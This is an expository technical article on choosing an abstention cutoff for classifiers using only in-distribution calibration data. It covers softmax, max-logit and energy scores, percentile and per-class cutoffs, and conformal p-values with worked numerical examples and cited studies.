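# Setting an abstention cutoff from confidence scores when only familiar data are available

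## Confidence scores, cutoffs and the two kinds of error

Selective classification, or classification with a reject option, is a branch of machine learning in which a classifier may decline to answer. An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of the classes in its training data. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model that recognizes certain skin lesions and is then given, in a clinic, an image of a different skin condition or an image with no lesion. The model will still label the image as one of the lesions it was trained on. A selective classifier computes a confidence score for each input and abstains when the score falls below a cutoff, often so that a person can take over. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the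 idea, then about sixty years old, to deep neural networks.

The cutoff is usually chosen before deployment, when familiar inputs are plentiful and novel inputs are mostly unavailable. Familiar (in-distribution) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, while novel (out-of-distribution) inputs come from outside it and typically belong to a class the model never learned.

### Three confidence scores

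A neural classifier with K classes produces K real numbers, the logits z₁ to z_K, one per class. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Three common confidence scores use nothing but the logits:

- Maximum softmax probability: $\max_k p_k$
- Maximum logit: $\max_k z_k$
- Energy score: $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, the "log-sum-exp" of the logits

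Suppose an input has logits 5, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 158.5. The maximum softmax probability is 148.4/158.5 = 0.936, the maximum logit is 5, and the energy score is ln 158.5 = 5.066. Two variations on this input show that the scores don't always change together.

| Logits | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1 | 0.936 | 5 | 5.066 |
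| 1, −2, −3 | 0.936 | 1 | 1.066 |
| 5, 4.9, 1 | 0.520 | 5 | 5.654 |

The logits 1, −2 and −3 are the original ones minus 4. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so its maximum does not move, while the other two scores fall by 4. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, derive the general relation: the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both quantities tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so the subtraction cancels some of the signal. Their example is a real pair of images. A familiar photograph and a novel picture of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. (Liu and colleagues define energy with a minus sign, so that low energy marks a familiar input, and flip the sign before they apply a cutoff.)

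The logits 5, 4.9 and 1 illustrate a different weakness of softmax. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, point out that a classifier with hundreds of classes has many that look alike. Softmax spreads probability among the lookalikes, so even a familiar image gets a low score when its exact class is hard to determine. The maximum logit does not have this problem. They compared the two scores by AUROC, the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random novel one (50% is chance). On a large collection of scene photographs, the mean AUROC was 76.0% for softmax and 85.8% for the maximum logit. On a small ten-class data set, the gap was only 0.14 percentage points.

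No confidence score works best everywhere. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, call the maximum logit the simplest and most powerful method, then improve on it by adding further logits. By contrast, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) states that a softmax score generally separates familiar from novel inputs better than the maximum logit because it uses all the logits. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the energy score beat softmax on average but had a lower AUROC on two of the six novel data sets.

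None of these scores is a probability of being correct, even maximum softmax probability, which looks like one. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which established maximum softmax probability as a baseline detector, reports that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. A cutoff of 0.9 therefore does not mean that nine in ten accepted answers are correct. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that a score used for selection only needs to rank inputs sensibly. The effect of any particular cutoff has to be measured on data.

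### The decision rule and its four rates

Write s(x) for the score of input x, with higher values meaning more familiar, and c for the cutoff. The system answers if s(x) ≥ c and abstains if s(x) < c. Four rates describe the result:

- The false rejection rate is the share of familiar inputs on which the system abstains.
- The missed-novelty rate is the share of novel inputs that it accepts.
- Coverage is the share of all inputs that it accepts and answers.
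- Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted inputs.

The following ten inputs, with invented scores, go to a classifier whose only labels are cat, dog and horse. Any answer to a novel input is wrong, because the correct label is not one of those three.

| Input | Kind | Maximum softmax | Answer if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | familiar | 0.99 | right |
| Cat | familiar | 0.97 | right |
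| Fox | novel | 0.94 | wrong |
| Dog | familiar | 0.91 | right |
| Cat | familiar | 0.86 | wrong |
| Horse | familiar | 0.80 | right |
| Zebra | novel | 0.72 | wrong |
| Dog | familiar | 0.63 | right |
| Goat | novel | 0.55 | wrong |
| Truck | novel | 0.41 | wrong |

Moving the cutoff up the list changes the rates as follows.

| Cutoff | False rejection | Missed novelty | Coverage | Selective risk |
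|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0/6 (0%) | 3/4 (75%) | 9/10 (90%) | 4/9 (44%) |
| 0.75 | 1/6 (17%) | 1/4 (25%) | 6/10 (60%) | 2/6 (33%) |
| 0.90 | 3/6 (50%) | 1/4 (25%) | 4/10 (40%) | 1/4 (25%) |
| 0.93 | 4/6 (67%) | 1/4 (25%) | 3/10 (30%) | 1/3 (33%) |
| 0.95 | 4/6 (67%) | 0/4 (0%) | 2/10 (20%) | 0/2 (0%) |

Raising the cutoff never lowers the false rejection rate or increases missed novelty, but it can reject more familiar inputs without catching any more novel ones. Moving the cutoff from 0.75 to 0.90 rejects two more familiar inputs and no additional novel ones, because the fox scores higher than both. Selective risk can rise or fall as the cutoff increases. It rises from 25% to 33% when the cutoff moves from 0.90 to 0.93, because the newly rejected input is a dog that the classifier had labeled correctly.

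The trade-off gets worse as the two groups of scores overlap more. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) illustrates this with two bell curves of standard deviation 1, centered at 4 for familiar inputs and 0 for novel ones. Holding missed novel inputs to 5% requires a cutoff of 1.645, and under 1% of familiar inputs score below it. If the novel scores were centered at 2, the same 5% would require a cutoff of 3.645, and 36% of familiar inputs would score below it.

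The two error rates do not depend on how common novel inputs are. Coverage and selective risk do. If γ is the share of novel inputs, F the false rejection rate, M the missed-novelty rate and r the error rate among accepted familiar inputs, then

$$\text{coverage} = (1-\gamma)(1-F) + \gamma M$$

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-F)\,r + \gamma M}{\text{coverage}}$$

In the ten-input example, γ is 40% and selective risk at a cutoff of 0.75 is 33%. If γ were 10% and everything else stayed the same, selective risk would be 23%. Familiar data alone can supply F and r, but not M or γ.

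*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to choose a cutoff. Designers can cap selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk.

### Kinds of input and aims of abstaining

Deployed classifiers also receive shifted inputs, which belong to a class from training but look different from the training data, such as a blurred photograph of a dog or a scan from a different hospital. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) produced such inputs by changing brightness, pixelating and blurring, and tested them separately from novel classes. They treat adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to cause a mistake, as a separate category.

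A shifted input counts toward coverage and, if the system accepts it, toward selective risk. It counts toward neither the false rejection rate nor the missed-novelty rate. Whether the system should abstain on it depends on what abstention is for.

Hendrycks and Gimpel treat detecting inputs from a different distribution and detecting wrong answers as separate aims. Dang and colleagues call the corresponding targets "out-of-distribution" and "out-of-model-scope" inputs. They chose to reject wrong answers, partly because the boundary of a distribution is ambiguous. A system with that aim should accept a blurred dog that it classifies correctly. It should reject the misclassified cat at 0.86, which a system built to reject unfamiliar inputs should accept.

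One score can detect both wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs reasonably well. In tests by Hendrycks and Gimpel, maximum softmax probability separated right from wrong answers on a ten-class image set with an AUROC of 93%, and separated familiar images from novel scenes with an AUROC of 95%. The results were weaker for text close to the training distribution. With a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the score separated newspaper words from weblog words with an AUROC of only 61%.

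The aim also affects which score to prefer. The highest softmax probability drops when two known classes are nearly tied, as with the logits 5, 4.9 and 1. This is useful for detecting errors, since the classifier is likely to pick the wrong class in a near tie, but it is a defect for detecting novelty.

### Why the calibration set stays out of training

The calibration set, used to choose the cutoff, consists of familiar examples that the model has not trained on. Reusing training examples would be easier, but a model tends to score them too high because the training loss was applied to them and not to new familiar inputs. Liu and colleagues explain that the standard loss pushes up the logit of the correct class on each training example and pushes down the others, and that overall it raises the energy score of the training data.

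Setting the cutoff from training examples causes different errors depending on the designer's rule. Suppose a designer wants to reject 5% of familiar inputs and picks the score below which 5% of the training examples fall. If new familiar inputs score lower than the training examples did, the system will reject more than 5% of them. A designer who instead wants to limit selective risk will set the cutoff too low, because the model makes few mistakes on examples it has fitted. The system then accepts too many wrong answers.

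The remedy is to split the data. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) train the score on one part of a familiar data set and evaluate it on the other, and the parts need not be equal. The held-out examples then have the same relation to the model as future familiar inputs, as the exchangeability assumption requires. *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) calls the independence provided by the split essential to a finite-sample guarantee. The drawback, as *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) notes, is that the model learns from fewer examples and is likely to be less accurate.

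Calibration data must also be free of outliers. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) examines calibration sets with outliers mixed in among the familiar examples. The outliers usually look less familiar than the rest, so they lower the cutoff. The false rejection rate then falls well below its target, and the system catches fewer novel inputs.

Geifman and El-Yaniv call the data for choosing the cutoff a "training set". In their experiment on small photographs, it was half of the validation set, about 5,000 images, and the network had already finished training.

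### The meaning of "false positive"

Papers on this subject differ in which class they call positive, so the meaning of "false positive" differs too. At a cutoff of 0.75, the ten inputs above give three different false positive rates, depending on the definition used.

| Source | A false positive is | Rate at cutoff 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Vishwakarma and colleagues | a novel input accepted | 1/4 (25%) |
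| Bates and colleagues | a familiar input flagged as an outlier | 1/6 (17%) |
| Dang and colleagues | a correct prediction rejected | 1/5 (20%) |

Bates and colleagues also use the false discovery rate, which has a different denominator. It is the expected share of flagged inputs that are familiar. At a cutoff of 0.75, the system flags four inputs and one of them is familiar, so the observed share is 25%.

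The disagreement affects published comparisons. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that two papers used "FPR@95", the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, for different metrics. Some papers omitted the definition. The direction of the score also varies. In their own paper, a higher score means a more novel input.

From here on, "false rejection" means abstaining on a familiar input, and "missed novelty" means accepting a novel one. Vishwakarma and colleagues call the missed-novelty rate the false positive rate, and their true positive rate is 1 minus the false rejection rate. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) also treats familiar inputs as positive, so its "true negative rate" is 1 minus the missed-novelty rate. Bates and colleagues call the false rejection rate the false positive rate. The false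 positive rate used by Dang and colleagues has no exact equivalent here, because it concerns correct predictions on inputs of any origin.

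## Fixing the share of familiar inputs that are accepted

The most common way to choose a cutoff is to decide what share of familiar inputs the system should accept, usually 95%, and to read the cutoff off the calibration set. This takes no novel inputs and no labels, only scores. With 1,000 calibration examples, the steps are:

1. Compute the confidence score of every example.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
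3. Set the cutoff c to the 51st score, so that the lowest 50 fall below it.
4. In deployment, answer if s(x) ≥ c and abstain otherwise.

If no two scores are equal, 950 of the 1,000 examples pass. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSDE*, write the rule as a formula. Let $\hat F(t)$ be the share of calibration scores at or below t, and α the share of familiar inputs to reject. Their cutoff is

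$$\lambda = \inf\{t : \hat F(t) \ge \alpha\}$$

With α = 0.05, this is the 50th score. The system accepts only scores strictly above it, which divides the calibration set at the same point. They also treat the rule as a statistical test. For a new input, $\hat F(s(x))$ estimates how often a familiar input would score that low, and the system abstains when the estimate is under 5%. The system abstains on close to, but not exactly, 5% of new familiar inputs, and conformal calibration adds a small correction for the size of the calibration set.

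### Where the 95% comes from

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) describes an early detector called ODIN. It divides the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax, and alters each image slightly in the direction that raises its softmax score. The paper compares detectors with each cutoff set to accept 95% of familiar images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, plain softmax wrongly accepted 34.7% of the novel images in one test, and ODIN wrongly accepted 4.3%.

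Liang and colleagues used novel data as well as familiar data to get that result. For each novel data set, they held out 1,000 novel images and chose the temperature and alteration size at which the fewest of them were mistaken for familiar ones. They reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant. But Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) cautioned in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* that novel images may be unavailable and that settings tuned on one kind of novelty may not suit another.

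The energy score has no settings to tune except the cutoff, which Liu and colleagues chose from familiar data so that a high fraction of familiar inputs would be accepted. With the cutoff set to accept 95% of familiar CIFAR-10 images, energy missed an average of 33.0% of novel images across six data sets, compared with 51.0% for softmax. It missed fewer even on the two data sets where its AUROC was lower. On house numbers, energy had an AUROC of 91.0%, compared with 91.9% for softmax, but missed 35.6% of the images rather than 48.5%. The two measures can disagree because AUROC summarizes performance over all possible cutoffs, not just the one a deployed system uses.

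Accepting 95% of familiar inputs is a convention. *Tree-based Ensemble Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) also reports results at 90%. In *RAINPROOF*, a study of translation systems and chatbots, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) used the training set to choose a cutoff that accepted at least 80% of familiar data. They chose the lower figure because even carefully built data sets can contain many outliers.

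We can use the bell curves from the previous section, with familiar scores centered at 4 and novel scores at either 0 or 2, to calculate how often each of these choices leads to errors.

| Familiar inputs accepted | Cutoff | Missed novelty, novel mean 0 | Missed novelty, novel mean 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.67 | 4.7% | 62.8% |
| 95% | 2.36 | 0.9% | 36.1% |
| 90% | 2.72 | 0.3% | 23.6% |
| 80% | 3.16 | 0.1% | 12.3% |

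Lowering the share of familiar inputs accepted from 95% to 80% makes false rejections four times as common. The change greatly reduces missed novelty if the novel inputs resemble familiar ones, but has little effect otherwise. A designer with only familiar data can fill in the first two columns but not the last two.

### Only the order of the scores matters

Suppose a designer replaces every score s(x) with g(s(x)), where g is a strictly increasing function such as the logarithm. The sorted calibration list keeps its order, so the cutoff is still the 51st score, which is now g(c) instead of c. Since g(s(x)) ≥ g(c) exactly when s(x) ≥ c, every input gets the same decision as before. For example, a softmax cutoff of 0.60 becomes a log-softmax cutoff of −0.51.

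Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compare hypothetical detectors that all separate familiar from novel inputs perfectly, and prefer the one with the widest gap between the two groups because more cutoffs would work. This makes sense if the cutoff is chosen as a fixed number. The argument is weaker under the percentile rule, because an increasing transformation of the scores can widen the gap without changing any decisions. The researchers acknowledge that their proposed metric, which rewards wide gaps, is sensitive to such transformations.

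Changing the softmax temperature looks like a transformation of this kind, but with three or more classes it can reorder inputs. Take one input with logits 3, 0, 0 and another with logits 10, 8, 0:

| Logits | Maximum softmax, temperature 1 | Maximum softmax, temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 0.909 | 0.403 |
| 10, 8, 0 | 0.881 | 0.457 |

The first input ranks higher than the second at temperature 1 but lower at temperature 10, so changing ODIN's temperature could change which images passed.

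Softmax and energy also order inputs differently. In the previous section's examples, softmax ranks the logits 5, 2, 1 above 5, 4.9, 1, while energy does the reverse, so no increasing function converts one score into the other. A system using softmax and a system using energy can therefore each accept 95% of familiar inputs and still disagree about which ones.

The maximum logit and the energy score agree more often. Guarrera and colleagues give the bounds, which at temperature 1 are

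$$\max_k z_k < \text{energy score} \le \max_k z_k + \ln K$$

With ten classes, the maximum logit and energy must rank two inputs in the same order if their maximum logits differ by at least ln 10, or about 2.30. Closer pairs can swap. In CIFAR-10 tests with 95% of familiar inputs accepted, the maximum logit missed 39% of novel inputs, energy missed 38%, and softmax missed 57%.

### Benchmark cutoffs and deployed cutoffs

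Published results usually appear as "FPR at 95% TPR", which in most of these papers means the share of novel inputs accepted when 95% of familiar inputs are accepted. Evaluators usually set the cutoff from the test data. They find the score that 95% of the familiar test images reach, then count the novel images that also reach it. For instance, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the official CIFAR test images as its familiar data.

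A deployed system has to fix its cutoff before its inputs arrive. The benchmark's false rejection rate is 5% by construction, but the deployed system's rate may be 4% or 7%, which would also change the share of novel inputs it misses. In the bell-curve example with a novel mean of 2, that share would be 40% at a false rejection rate of 4% and 30% at 7%, compared with 36% at 5%.

The mismatch is worse in papers that treat novel inputs as the positive class. In those papers, "95% TPR" means that the detector flags 95% of novel inputs, so the cutoff depends on the novel data set, as in the previous section's bell-curve example. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that benchmarks treat each pairing of familiar and novel data as a separate task, with a cutoff that may differ between pairings, whereas a real system needs a single cutoff for all inputs. They recommend setting the cutoff on familiar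 data, or on novel data kept out of the final evaluation, and using it unchanged for every novel data set.

### Missed novelty at the 95% cutoff

Vishwakarma and colleagues warn that a cutoff set to accept 95% of familiar inputs can also accept between 60% and 96% of novel ones, a range they take from *OpenOOD* (2022), a collection of nine benchmarks. The methods in it are several years old, but more recent figures for ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, are not much better.

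*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports results for 14 ImageNet classifiers on three novel data sets. Missed novelty averaged 66.5%, and switching to the maximum logit, the energy score or the entropy of the softmax probabilities still left it above 60%. The rates for five of the classifiers on ImageNet-OOD, one of the novel sets, are listed below.

| Classifier | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit |
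|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-50 (DINO) | 80.4% | 83.0% |
| ViT-S/16 | 79.7% | 80.3% |

Deeper ResNets missed fewer novel inputs, but with softmax, going from 18 layers to 50 lowered the miss rate by less than six percentage points. The maximum logit did slightly worse than softmax in every row, although Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues had found it clearly better on scene photographs. The same work also tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and most novel inputs passed the cutoff there too.

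An average over novel data sets can hide near-total failure on one of them. *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports that ODIN, tested on ImageNet, missed 42.0% of the images in one novel set and 99.9% in another. Its AUROC on the second was 41.5%, worse than chance. The 4.3% from 2017 came from one pairing of data sets, so it is weak evidence of how ODIN would do on others.

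Guarrera and colleagues found a similar spread on CIFAR-10. With a single maximum-logit cutoff, one classifier accepted 9% of a set of cropped scenes and 61% of photographs of animals outside its classes. Novel sets whose logits were closer to the familiar ones tended to be accepted more often (the correlation between distance and acceptance was −0.57). For reasons like these, *In or Out?* (2023) recommends always publishing the distribution of results over novel classes, so that readers can look up the kinds of novelty that matter to them.

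### How many rejected inputs are novel

Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 100 of them are novel. The system rejects 5% of the familiar inputs and misses half of the novel ones.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Novel | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 545 | 9,455 | 10,000 |

Only 50 of the 545 rejected inputs are novel, or 9%. A person who reviews the rejections will see about ten familiar inputs for every novel one. In the notation of the previous section, where γ is the share of inputs that are novel,

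$$\text{novel share of rejections} = \frac{\gamma(1-M)}{\gamma(1-M) + (1-\gamma)F}$$

A better confidence score alone can't fix the low share of novel inputs among rejections. Even if the system caught all 100 novel inputs, rejecting 5% of the familiar ones would mean that only 100 of the 595 rejected inputs, or 17%, were novel. Cutting false rejections to 0.5% would raise that share to about half if the system still caught 50 novel inputs, but the lower cutoff lets more novel inputs through. In the bell-curve example with a novel mean of 2, the same change would make the system miss 72% of novel inputs instead of 36%.

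The result depends heavily on how common novel inputs are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs were novel, the same two error rates would produce 500 novel rejections and 450 familiar ones, so most rejections would be correct. Guarrera and colleagues point out that small errors in the cutoff also matter more when novel inputs are rare. With 100 novel inputs, raising the false rejection rate from 5% to 6% adds 99 rejections, about twice the number of novel inputs the system rejects.

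### Separate cutoffs for each predicted class

A single cutoff controls the false rejection rate over all familiar inputs together, not within each class. If a classifier tends to give cats lower scores than trucks, most of the rejected 5% will be cats. Guarrera and colleagues proposed applying the percentile rule to each class separately:

1. Group the calibration examples by the class that the classifier predicts for them.
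2. Find the 5th percentile of the scores within each group.
3. In deployment, compare each input's score with the cutoff for its predicted class.

The method groups inputs by predicted class because the true class of a new input is unknown. It doesn't compare scores between classes, so a score of 7 may be accepted for an input predicted to be a cat but rejected for one predicted to be a truck. The method is designed for label shift, in which some classes become more common, changing the overall false rejection rate of a single cutoff.

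The following results are for the maximum logit, with a target of 95% acceptance. "Lowest class" is the lowest acceptance rate in any single class.

| Familiar data | Classes | Lowest class, one cutoff | Lowest class, separate cutoffs | Missed novelty, one cutoff | Missed novelty, separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (WideResNet) | 10 | 91.2% | 94.9% | 39% | 42% |
| German traffic signs (AlexNet) | 43 | 75.9% | 93.3% | 33% | 35% |
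| CIFAR-100 (WideResNet) | 100 | 83.8% | 93.9% | 73% | 71% |
| ImageNet (DenseNet) | 1,000 | 72.9% | 90.0% | 57% | 65% |

With a single cutoff for all classes on ImageNet, the system rejected 27% of the familiar images in the worst class and none in the best. Separate cutoffs for each class made these rates far more even but increased the share of novel images the system missed. Guarrera and colleagues call this increase slight, which is fair for CIFAR-10, where it was three percentage points, but less so for ImageNet, where it was eight.

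Separate cutoffs for each class can miss more or fewer novel inputs than a single cutoff, because they are lower for some classes and higher for others. The result depends on which classes the classifier assigns to novel inputs, and the distribution can be very uneven. When Guarrera and colleagues gave pictures of house numbers to a CIFAR-100 classifier, it assigned most of them to a single class. Whether those images were accepted would then depend mostly on that class's cutoff.

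With a separate cutoff for each class, the reported acceptance rates probably differ less between classes than they would on new familiar inputs. On CIFAR-10, their standard deviation across the ten classes was 0.03 percentage points, but with about 1,000 new test images per class, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of around 0.7 points. Guarrera and colleagues most likely measured acceptance on the same images they had used to set the cutoffs.

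Splitting the calibration set also makes each cutoff less reliable. If 50,000 calibration images cover 1,000 classes evenly, a single 5% cutoff for all classes has 2,500 scores below it. Each class has only 50 images, so its own cutoff depends on the two or three lowest scores. The false rejection rate for that class on new inputs would typically be off by about three percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for a group of 1,000 images. A group of ten can't represent a 5% rate, since rejecting one example means rejecting 10%. Guarrera and colleagues name classes with few examples as the method's main limitation, because real data sets often have many of them.

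It is not obvious how to form the groups for text generators. A language model makes a sequence of predictions over its whole vocabulary, and Darrin and colleagues argue that a cutoff for each class would have to become a cutoff for each token, or rely on some other division that nobody has defined. They use one cutoff for the whole output.

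## Conformal calibration and its guarantee on false rejections

Conformal calibration is a version of the percentile rule that provably limits how often the system rejects new familiar inputs. The limit holds for any confidence score, any distribution of familiar inputs and any size of calibration set, provided the calibration inputs and new familiar inputs are exchangeable. It does not limit how often the system fails to reject novel inputs.

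### Ranks and the conformal p-value

Random quantities are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card limits what the next one can be. A set of summer photographs followed by a test photograph from winter is not exchangeable, because the winter photograph always comes last.

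The conformal p-value compares the score of a new input x with the n calibration scores. Bates and colleagues define it as

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(X_i) \le s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

A small p-value means that few calibration examples look as unfamiliar as x, and the system abstains when p(x) ≤ α. Suppose α is 0.2 and the nine calibration scores are 0.52, 0.61, 0.70, 0.78, 0.83, 0.88, 0.93, 0.96 and 0.99. An input that scores 0.65 has two calibration scores below it, so its p-value is 3/10 and the system answers. An input that scores 0.55 has one below it, so its p-value is 2/10 and the system abstains.

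The limit on false rejections follows from an argument about ranks. Suppose x is familiar and no two of the n + 1 scores are equal.

1. Rank all n + 1 scores from lowest to highest. The rank of x is one plus the number of calibration scores below it, so p(x) is this rank divided by n + 1.
2. By exchangeability, x is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.
3. The system abstains if the rank is at most α(n + 1). There are k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ such ranks, where the brackets mean rounding down.
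4. The probability of a false rejection is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at most α.

Ties can only lower this probability. The formula counts a calibration score equal to s(x) as lower, so the p-value is at least as large as it would be after random tie-breaking. Without ties, the false rejection probability lies between ⌊α(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1) and α (*Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition*, 2025). These bounds differ by less than 1/(n + 1), so the probability is close to α when the calibration set is large.

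The guarantee holds regardless of the quality of the score. It would hold even if every input received a random score, but the cutoff would then reject novel inputs no more often than familiar ones.

Because the ranks should be equally likely, the set-up can also be checked on additional familiar data. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) recommends computing p-values for these data and checking that they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A clear excess of small values would suggest that the calibration examples and the additional data are not exchangeable.

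### A small correction to the percentile rule

The condition p(x) ≤ α holds exactly when s(x) is below the kth lowest calibration score, so conformal calibration is a percentile rule with its cutoff at that score. With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.05, k is ⌊50.05⌋ = 50. A new familiar input falls below the 50th score with probability 50/1,001, or 4.995%. The procedure in the previous section used the 51st score, which gives a probability of 51/1,001, or 5.09%.

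The correction matters more when the calibration set is small. With 20 examples, the percentile rule sets the cutoff at the second-lowest score, leaving one score below it. A new familiar input falls below that cutoff with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, almost twice the 5% target. Conformal calibration sets the cutoff at the lowest score, which reduces the probability to 1/21, or 4.8%.

With n calibration examples, no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1). For 18 examples the minimum is 1/19, or about 0.053, so at α = 0.05 the system would answer every input, however strange. To be able to reject anything, it needs at least 19 examples at α = 0.05, 99 at α = 0.01, and 999 at α = 0.001.

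Randomization can avoid this minimum. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, analyze a p-value drawn at random between p(x) and the next lower possible value. With nine calibration examples, an input that scores below all of them gets a random value between 0 and 0.1, so at α = 0.05 the system rejects it half the time. The false rejection rate is then exactly 5%. But chance determines which of the lowest-scoring inputs the system rejects, and Deng and Fu conclude that randomization is not generally a substitute for more calibration data.

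### The false rejection rate for one calibration set

The guarantee so far is marginal, meaning it holds on average over possible calibration sets. A designer usually has only one set, and if its lowest scores happen to be unusually high, the cutoff will be too high and the system will reject too many familiar inputs for as long as that cutoff is in use.

The size of this effect has an exact description if the calibration examples are independent draws, a stronger condition than exchangeability, and the scores have no ties. Let F(t) be the probability that a familiar input scores at or below t. The realized false rejection rate is F evaluated at the kth lowest calibration score. Applying F to the calibration scores turns them into n independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. The realized rate is therefore the kth smallest of n uniform numbers, which has a Beta distribution:

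$$\text{realized rate} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k)$$

Its mean is μ = k/(n + 1), and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)/(n+2)}$. The calibration sizes below all give a mean of exactly 5%.

| Calibration examples | Distribution | Standard deviation | Rate exceeded by one set in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Beta(1, 19) | 4.8 points | 11.4% |
| 99 | Beta(5, 95) | 2.2 points | 7.9% |
| 999 | Beta(50, 950) | 0.7 points | 5.9% |
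| 9,999 | Beta(500, 9500) | 0.2 points | 5.3% |

With 99 examples, about 44% of calibration sets produce a realized false rejection rate above 5%. The marginal guarantee still holds because it limits the average rate across calibration sets, and the other sets bring that average down to at most 5%.

Stricter targets need more data. Bates and colleagues point out that the spread of the realized rate, relative to the target α, is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$. With α = 0.01 and n = 1,600 calibration examples, the realized rate still has about a 3% chance of exceeding 1.5%.

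Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the Beta distribution on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs with about 530,000 extra images. They divided these into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images, set a cutoff from each at α = 0.1, and measured its false rejection rate on the remaining images. A Beta distribution fitted to the 53 rates had parameters very close to the predicted ones, which imply a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. All the images came from one pool, so the experiment confirms the mathematics where exchangeability holds by design. It does not test whether deployed systems meet that condition. (The p-value formula printed by Novello and colleagues counts in the wrong direction for their score, and would give the most novel inputs the largest p-values.)

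### Stricter cutoffs and their cost

A calibration-conditional guarantee applies to the false rejection rate that results from the calibration set actually drawn. That rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. The designer chooses δ, the tolerated chance of drawing a set that gives a higher rate.

Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, obtain this guarantee directly from the Beta distribution. They replace the rule p(x) ≤ α with p(x) ≤ a, for some smaller a, and find a by repeated halving:

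1. Start with 0 and 1 as the lower and upper limits for a.
2. Try the midpoint, and compute the rate that the corresponding Beta distribution exceeds with probability δ.
3. If that rate is above α, make the midpoint the new upper limit. Otherwise make it the new lower limit.
4. Stop when the two limits correspond to neighboring ranks, and use the lower rank.

With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this search gives the following cutoffs. The last column shows missed novelty at the average false rejection rate, calculated from the earlier bell curves, with familiar scores centered at 4 and novel scores at 2. Missed novelty was 36% at a false rejection rate of 5%.

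| Calibration examples | Marginal cutoff | Stricter cutoff | Average false rejection | Missed novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5th lowest score | 2nd lowest | 2.0% | 52% |
| 999 | 50th lowest | 41st lowest | 4.1% | 40% |
| 9,999 | 500th lowest | 472nd lowest | 4.7% | 37% |

The stronger guarantee requires a much lower cutoff with 99 examples but only a slightly lower one with 9,999. It also raises the minimum size of the calibration set from 19 to 45. Even a cutoff at the lowest calibration score is too high if none of the n examples comes from the lowest 5% of familiar scores. The probability of that is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 10% at n = 45.

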